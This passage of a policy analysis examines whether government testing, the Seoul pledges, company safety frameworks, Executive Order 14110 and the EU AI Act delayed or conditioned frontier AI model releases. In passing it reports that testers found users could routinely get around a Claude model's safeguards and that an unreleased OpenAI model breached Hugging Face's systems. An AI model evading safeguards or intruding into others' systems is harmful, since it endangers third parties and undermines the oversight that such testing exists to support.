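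By spring, *Politico* had reported that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee said it was concerned about this, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had refused to make changes. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied access and give the company's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department a similar question and got no response.

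The committee qualified its statement with "if true", and the institute certainly had some access. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Gemini test had not been public knowledge until then, so the public record was a poor guide to the institute's work.

The dispute over access does not settle whether testing delayed releases. If companies withheld models from the institute and launched them anyway, the Bletchley understanding did not bind them in practice. If they handed the models over, testing delayed a release only if the company was otherwise ready and waited for the results, and none of these accounts describes a company doing so. The dispute does show that a refusal would have had no legal consequence, and the most the committee could ask was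 that the government name the company.

### What the tests involved, and the American agreements

TIME gives the fullest of these accounts of how the tests worked. The institute's staff connected to models running on the companies' computers, which raised the worry that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers kept classified material out of their questions. To learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, they would ask for detailed advice about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that can help with a harmless virus can also help with a dangerous one.

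Testers used such methods on Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test told TIME that it found no significant risks that were not already known. That result gave Google no new reason to delay, so it can't show what Google would have done if the test had found serious new risks.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, made a similar arrangement by signing memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) adds that the institute intended to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart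 on recommendations.

These agreements were firmer than anything published after Bletchley. They had named parties, a named recipient and a stated time, and Wang and colleagues accepted them as the only evidence that any signatory of the White House pledges was sharing non-public information with the government. But Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. Access before release can also mean access only the day before, and a company may follow the feedback it receives, put it off until the next version or ignore it.

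The two institutes soon tested models together, including a version of Claude. TIME reports that they found it better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. An authority with the power to block releases might have refused approval until Anthropic fixed the safeguards, but the institutes could only pass on their findings. They had not set a level of ability or weakness at which a model would fail, and in January 2025 the British institute was still working on thresholds that might one day trigger stricter regulation.

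The tests may still have changed how some models were released. A developer that learns of a weakness a few weeks before launch can add a filter or more refusal training without moving the date, and that would count as an effect on the release if the developer would not otherwise have done it. But the British institute often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The MPs had asked for this information. Without it, it is hard to check whether government testing made launches safer or slowed them down.

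British testing remained voluntary through 2025. Before the 2024 election, the Labour party had promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but no such bill had appeared in Parliament by January 2025. Irving told TIME that friendly relations with the companies were hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. That October, an MP asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-release tests would affect the level of risk. The minister replied that the institute tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

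### Who gets to test first in 2026

In 2026, when Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, the British institute was the only non-American body given access to assess it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week the institute had published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. In CEPA's account, Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos back, so the test did not cause the restriction. The speed of the evaluation does suggest that such tests need not delay a release, because a company can easily fit one week of testing into its launch preparations.

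By September 2026 the British institute's access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that the companies were American and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

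If the report is accurate, two companies that had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing released new models without the British test being done first, and did so at the request of a government that had also taken part. This is about as direct evidence as the record offers on whether the Bletchley understanding held.

The American request is harder to classify. It came three months after President Trump's order set up voluntary pre-release reviews. It changed which government saw the models first, but Kelly reports no change to either company's launch date.

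## Pledges not to release above a risk threshold: Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a promise from sixteen companies not to release a model at all if they could not keep its risks within limits. The earlier White House and Bletchley pledges had not mentioned withholding a model, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already set similar limits in their own policies.

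### What the sixteen companies promised

Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the follow-up summit in Paris.

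Each of the original sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Companies would go ahead with a model only if they judged that the risk left after safeguards was below the threshold. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published.

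The Seoul pledge is stricter than the White House pledge, under which a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway. A Seoul signatory that accepted such a finding would have to fix the problem or withhold the model. How much this restricts a company depends on who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has reached it.

Under the Seoul pledges, each company sets its own risk threshold. Governments and other "trusted actors" were to give input, but companies did not need their approval. According to Freshfields, a law firm, ministers from 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared thresholds before the Paris summit, which would have given outsiders a common standard for judging companies. The frameworks that companies later published still use each company's own thresholds.

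The company also judges whether a model has reached the threshold, and nobody outside the company has to see that assessment before release. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

Finally, a company can change its threshold. Signatories' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs of the pledge "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The promise not to release is in the fourth paragraph, so a company could argue that it may revise even that promise if it explains why. One could object that only the approach may change, not the outcome it serves. But that outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which would be hard to hold any company to.

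Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help a biology graduate make a known weapon, and its tests suggest that a new model could. The company adds filters, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model. An outsider who thought the filters were weak could object, but couldn't show that the company had broken its pledge, because the pledge depends on the company's own assessment. The pledge thus created a condition for release, but the company sets that condition, judges whether it has been met and can change it.

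### Who published a framework

Most signatories had published something by the Paris deadline, but the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen had not fully met the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten although it had published a framework, so the group was grading what companies published as well as whether they published on time. It found all the companies' risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

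METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten were original signatories, and two, Magic and Nvidia, were not. The comparison below covers those ten and the six original signatories missing from METR's list.

| Original signatories | Safety framework | Condition for halting deployment, on METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before the Seoul summit | Yes |
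| Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Published after Seoul, by the Paris deadline | Yes |
| xAI | Draft by the deadline, full version in August 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Published after Seoul, by the Paris deadline | No |
| IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None on METR's list | None |

Nine of the sixteen companies had written down when they would hold a model back, which was their most distinctive promise. The nine clauses vary a lot. Amazon says it will not deploy a model above its thresholds until it has found and applied adequate safeguards. Naver says that "in theory" there may be systems it should not deploy. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

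xAI's clause is the easiest to check because it has numbers in it. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. A model that lied 49% of the time on that test would pass. An outsider with the test could at least catch xAI breaking this rule, which is more than can be said for most of the others, but it would take a remarkably dishonest model to delay a launch.

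### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul pledge concerns Google's late publication of a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked the model.

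The wording of the pledge supports Google, because it sets no deadline for signatories to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, or to be open about how they carried out the rest of the pledge. The parliamentarians had a better case on the pledge's purpose. Google called the model experimental, but it was one of the most capable in the world, and people used it for three weeks without the report that was supposed to tell them about its risks.

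Google launched the model before publishing its model card, so it didn't treat the card as a condition of release. Doing so would have meant finishing the card sooner or launching later. The parliamentarians could not penalize Google for the delay. The late card doesn't show that Google broke its non-release promise, because that would take evidence that the model's risks exceeded Google's own thresholds and that Google knew it.

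### Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards

A safety framework more plausibly changed the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to apply specific safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. One such capability is significantly helping people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards for that capability, called ASL-3, include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security around the model's weights.

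Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, although it had not established that the model could give this kind of help. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but slower and better studies don't show that it is high. In such cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

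As far as outsiders can tell, the framework did put conditions on the release. Anthropic writes that it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older and lighter ASL-2 safeguards, as one would expect if it was using the framework to choose each model's safeguards. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic is describing its own motives. A company worried enough about biological weapons to write such a policy might have built the classifiers without it.

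There is much less reason to think the framework delayed Opus 4. Anthropic reports that introducing ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations, and does not mention delaying any launch. Under the policy then in force, it could also avoid a delay if the full safeguards weren't ready, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

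The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also records that the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch for which it had to meet that standard. The change reduced the range of people against whom Anthropic had to protect the model's weights. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

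Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind requires many people to have unguarded access to the model, and that a trick that defeats the filters for everyone is more likely to give them that access than an employee stealing the weights. This may well be right. But in the delay formula, when a company meets a duty depends on what the duty is, and here Anthropic could change the duty in the final week. It is not public whether Anthropic would have met the earlier wording by 22 May.

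The Seoul summit had little to do with any of this. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and had already defined ASL-3 in significant detail. At most, the summit may have made it harder for Anthropic to back out, since the company had now promised two governments that it would have thresholds and act on them. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted to launch Opus 4 without the safeguards and held back because of that promise.

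### Whether the pledge worked by spreading frameworks into law

A more promising defence of the Seoul pledge is that it worked indirectly, by getting many companies to write frameworks that legislators then made compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report prepared for the summit, said at the time that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

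More companies published frameworks after the Seoul summit. METR had three to study in August 2024 and twelve by the end of 2025, and several companies published theirs within days of the Paris deadline. This is hard to explain without the Seoul pledge. But the pledge had the least effect on the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which built most of the large models on Epoch AI's list, all had frameworks before the summit. OpenAI (2023) published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, only days before the summit, and may have done so sooner because of it.

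Laws then began to require safety frameworks. CSIS compared nine schemes, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul pledge, and found that all of them include a duty to have and publish a safety framework. It also found that the American bills that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did. These findings are consistent with the claim that voluntary frameworks helped lead to these laws, but they don't show that the Seoul pledge did, because legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy even if there had been no summit. Anthropic says its own policy informed the laws.

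The argument is weakest on what became enforceable. The EU's code comes closest to the Seoul promise because a company that signs it may put a model on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the requirement is only as strict as the framework each company writes.

Companies have since begun to separate the documents that cover their legal duties from those that set out their voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI 2026). It kept its Preparedness Framework, which covers, among other things, practices that go beyond those requirements. This separation allows a company to keep its strictest promises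 in a document that no authority enforces.

Even if the Seoul pledges helped produce these laws, any effect on a launch date would have come through the laws, none of which carried penalties for frontier developers before 2026.

### How companies rewrote their stopping clauses

By the time penalties did arrive, the two companies with the longest-standing frameworks had loosened their promises to stop.

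OpenAI changed its release limits in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it now said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The exception for rivals matters more, because it lets the least careful competitor set the limit for everyone. The Seoul pledge contains no such exception.

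In Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. This commitment also had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

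On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, giving two main reasons. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that the commitment gave it a motive not to acknowledge dangerous capabilities, because doing so had such serious consequences. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, so the conditions it had placed on models like Opus 4 remained in force.

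What remains of the stopping clause covers only models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead over its competitors, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its relevant competitors can make that argument, and it has yet to match them.

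That leaves out the case where a careless rival is close behind, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most and the old promise would have mattered most. In April 2026, the company added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so. Its website still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

Opinions differ on how much was lost. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and partly because the exception had always made the promise conditional. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Their view makes it hard to argue that the old clause was about to constrain Anthropic,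 but it is odd to defend the company's handling of a promise to two governments by saying that informed observers never expected it to keep that promise.

Whether the change broke the Seoul pledge depends on whether the clause that lets approaches evolve covers the promise not to release. Anthropic published its reasons at length, as that clause requires. If the clause does cover the promise, Anthropic complied with the pledge even though it dropped the most demanding part.

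On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest in its framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release.

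A threshold that OpenAI had written years earlier influenced how it handled a model, though the breach makes it hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, just as a model reached the framework's top level for the first time. It said it wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what newer models can do, which could make the rules stricter. OpenAI does not need outside approval to adopt the new version.

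Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation to control the pace of frontier development across the industry.

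## A duty to report training and tests: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the pledges from the White House, Bletchley and Seoul, it had legal force. It required companies to give the US government information about their largest training runs, their protections for model weights and their safety test results, but it did not require them to wait for a reply before releasing a model.

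### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

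Nobody can know before training whether a model will fit that description, so the duty was based on training compute. The interim thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which are specialised rather than frontier models in the general-purpose sense.

Companies above the threshold had to report on three subjects:

- **Training.** Any current or planned training, and the physical and digital security around it.
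- **Weights.** Who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them.
- **Tests.** How the model performed in red-teaming based on guidance from NIST, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until NIST published its guidance, companies had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had done no such tests would have had nothing to report. Section 4.2 turned only part of the July 2023 pledges into law, although Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying them. The section required companies to hand over test results but set no deadline for testing. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the section as imposing testing requirements too, which is a fair reading of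 the clause on NIST's guidance. Even on that reading, a company could release a model before testing it.

The reporting duty applied to developing a model. A company that trained a very large model would have had to report even if it never released the model, and releasing it added no further duty.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Roll Call notes that President Trump used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods. For the AI reports, Commerce relied on a milder power to obtain information, which lets it require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Section 4.2 did not let officials approve, refuse or postpone a release, or give them access to the models. The US AI Safety Institute got access through its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

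### From the first survey to the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" their safety test results. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so the public does not know which companies replied or what they disclosed.

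The order had called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey did not provide. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify Commerce every January, April, July and October of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce would reply with questions about training, weights and tests. The company would have 30 days to answer and 14 days to revise any incomplete answers.

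None of these deadlines depended on the launch date. A company planning to start a large training run in June, for example, would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April. If it tested the model in November and launched it on 10 December, its next notification would have been due on 15 January, 36 days after the launch. Commerce's questions about the November tests might have come even later. The government could easily have learned of a dangerous result after the public had the model.

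Commerce also wanted the information to help the government decide whether it had to "stimulate development" of more of these models, which Commerce wrote in the draft rule that the armed forces' suppliers would need. These reasons had little to do with limiting model releases.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on his first day through Executive Order 14148, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the draft rule among those at the final stage. In theory Commerce could still have issued the rule, since its power to survey industry came from the Act and an older executive order, but it never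 did, and the quarterly reports never began.

### Which models passed the threshold

The table below lists the largest American models released while the order was in force, and three prominent models released in the months after it ended. The estimates are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
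| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| *Order revoked* | | *20 January 2025* | | |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |

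On these figures, none of the models released under the order reached the threshold. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the least certain case. Epoch AI calls its estimate for the model low-precision and based it partly on test scores. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error for that method, the model would be just over the threshold.

OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model released in full in December 2024, was probably below the threshold too, although Epoch AI gives no figure for it. In Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending, the base model, presumed to be GPT-4o, took at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, and the extra training for reasoning added at most about 30%, for a total of at most about 6.5 × 10^25.

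Commerce reached a similar conclusion in its draft rule, which put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use". But it cited *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which is also Epoch AI's work, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The range is strangely wide, given that Commerce had surveyed the likely developers eight months earlier, though it may have been protecting their confidential answers.

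The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to cover the next generation of models. Rahman and colleagues had projected that the largest models would pass it during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. Grok-3, the first model to pass it, was released a few weeks after the order was revoked.

### Models trained under the order and released after it

GPT-4.5 may have passed the threshold as well, despite its figure in the table. Epoch AI's spending analysis estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the theoretical maximum. At 35%, the smallest cluster and shortest run give:

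40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The largest cluster and longest run give about 5 × 10^26 operations. For the table's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 to be right, even the smallest cluster and shortest run would have to operate at about 21% of their maximum, which is low but possible. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to spread the training over several clusters, which can slow the chips down. Epoch AI notes that it has more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the total number of operations, so the higher range deserves more weight. GPT-4.5's training probably exceeded 10^26 operations.

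The run likely lasted from May to September 2024, while the order was in force. If it exceeded the threshold, OpenAI had to report it while planning and conducting it, even though the model came out after the revocation. The same is true of Grok-3, which xAI released less than six weeks after the revocation. Runs of this size take months, so most or all of its training must have happened under the order.

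OpenAI and xAI would have gained nothing by waiting for Trump to revoke the order before launching. The order imposed no duty at launch, and any duty to report the training had already arisen. This applies even to GPT-4.5, although the gap of about five months between the likely end of its training and its release might suggest that OpenAI waited.

A company could also have avoided reporting by keeping its models just below the threshold. If many had done so, we would expect several models at 80% or 90% of it. The five largest models released under the order were at 30% to 50%, and xAI then exceeded the threshold more than fourfold. There is no sign of avoidance here, though five models are too few to rule it out.

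### Overreach or a modest duty

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* recalled in July 2026 that Republicans and the AI industry saw the use of the Defense Production Act as an overreach. The Mercatus Center's paper describes the mismatch that critics disliked, in which section 4.2 relied on a law about national defence while the order as a whole was concerned with harms such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

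This objection is weaker against section 4.2 than against the order as a whole. The section covers models that could help with weapons or hacking, which are clearly defence matters, and leaves discrimination and jobs to other sections. A more serious worry is that the government was turning a power to study an industry's capacity into a permanent system for monitoring commercial products. If the quarterly rule had gone ahead, a court might have had to decide whether the power allowed this.

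Defenders thought the duty was modest. Roll Call noted that presidents have routinely used the Act to oversee companies for national security. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, argued that it would foster innovation while guarding against abuse. An official quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss said the rule aimed to help the government "keep pace with new developments". Some supporters wanted it to go further. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from an AI policy institute, recommended adding a voluntary channel for reports from company staff and third parties.

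The charge of overreach was about the president's authority, and it could be correct even if no launch was delayed. The claim that reporting would burden developers is relevant to launch timing, because enough paperwork might take staff away from finishing a model. Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, which is two and a half full-time employees at about 2,000 working hours each. Agencies have a motive to understate the burden of their rules, but even ten times that figure would be only 25 people. That is small for an industry in which OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Reporting could still have slowed a launch if it had occupied a few scarce safety specialists in the final weeks, but the draft rule's deadlines gave no particular reason to expect that.

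There is no public sign that the order changed launch dates, which is consistent with its defenders' view that it merely created a duty to inform. But this is weak evidence for that view, because on the best estimates no model released while the order was in force was above the threshold, and the more demanding quarterly duty never took effect. It is therefore hard to infer how a fully working version would have affected the release of GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

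A later argument for the order is that it might have prevented delays. In 2026 the government used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models after a dispute about how easily users could get around their safeguards. One person familiar with the situation told Axios that a shared way of grading such weaknesses might have made the controls unnecessary. Regular reports of red-team results could have led officials and companies to develop one, though section 4.2 itself contained no grading scale. The claim about the controls is also speculative and comes from a single anonymous source.

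### The order against the five questions

| Question | Models released under the order | Models released just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the order cover the model? | Probably not, with some doubt about Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Grok-3 yes, during training; GPT-4.5 probably; Claude Opus 4 uncertain |
| Was it in force at launch? | Yes | No |
| Did it require something before release? | No | No; reports on training could fall due earlier, but the launch did not depend on them |
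| Could an outsider stop the release or punish a breach? | Nobody could stop the release; the government could enforce the duty to report | Nobody could stop the release under the order |
| Is there evidence that the date or terms changed? | None | None |

By Epoch AI's estimates, no model gets a "yes" to both of the first two questions. Even if xAI had released Grok-3 in December 2024, it would only have had to give the government information about the model, and it could still have chosen the release date. The order legally required companies to report, but it placed no legal limit on when they could release a model, and there is no evidence that it limited any release in practice.

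## Duties on entering the European market: the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models arise when a company places a model on the European market. Under President Biden's order, by contrast, releasing a model gave its developer no additional duties to the government. Among these measures, the Act was the first legally binding one to affect the launch itself. It affects only launches in Europe, so a company that has not met its duties there can still launch everywhere else.

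Companies cannot avoid the duties by offering a model only through their own app. According to the European Commission, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and makes that system available. Some models that companies use only internally are exempt, but models with systemic risk are not.

### What the law requires

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, none of which sets a safety standard. The provider must document the model for the authorities, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

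Companies have further duties for models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will do so.

This deadline usually comes long before launch. GPT-4.5 predates the duty, but its training run illustrates the timescale. The run lasted at least 90 days, and OpenAI would have passed 10^25 operations after a little over eight, assuming it used the smallest cluster in Epoch AI's estimate at 35% of maximum speed. A company can also argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument, but Article 52 does not require the company to delay its launch while it waits for an answer.

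Under Article 55, the company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattack. The Article does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. An explicit rule against releasing a model whose risks are too high appears only in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act.

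The table below shows when each duty falls due.

| Duty | Source | Deadline | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Article 52 | Two weeks after the company knows | Nothing further |
| Documentation, information for other firms, copyright policy, training summary | Article 53 | When the model goes on the market | Keep the documentation current |
| Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, protect against cyberattack | Article 55 | No fixed date | Continues |
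| Report serious incidents | Article 55 | Without undue delay | Continues |
| Approve a safety framework | Code, Measure 1.1 | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before launch | Review at least yearly |
| Complete a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable | Code, Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | Before launch | Repeat after material changes |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | By launch, with some lateness allowed | Update, usually every six months |

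The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### What the Code requires before a launch

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains conditions on release, and it applies only to models with systemic risk.

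Before placing such a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment. It identifies the model's systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits set in its own framework. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold or restrict the model as necessary in the meantime.

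Unlike the White House pledges, the Code indicates how long testing should take. Evaluation teams must have enough time to do competent work, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testing for that long could delay a launch if a company finished its model late, but the company need not repeat earlier assessments that are still valid.

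Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first exempts models that are no riskier than an existing safe model, so it will rarely help a company launching its most capable model yet. The second exempts companies that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. The company can launch without the evaluators' approval and only has to report whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

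The Model Report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It also contains the test results, the safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators. Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market", so the Office may first see it on launch day.

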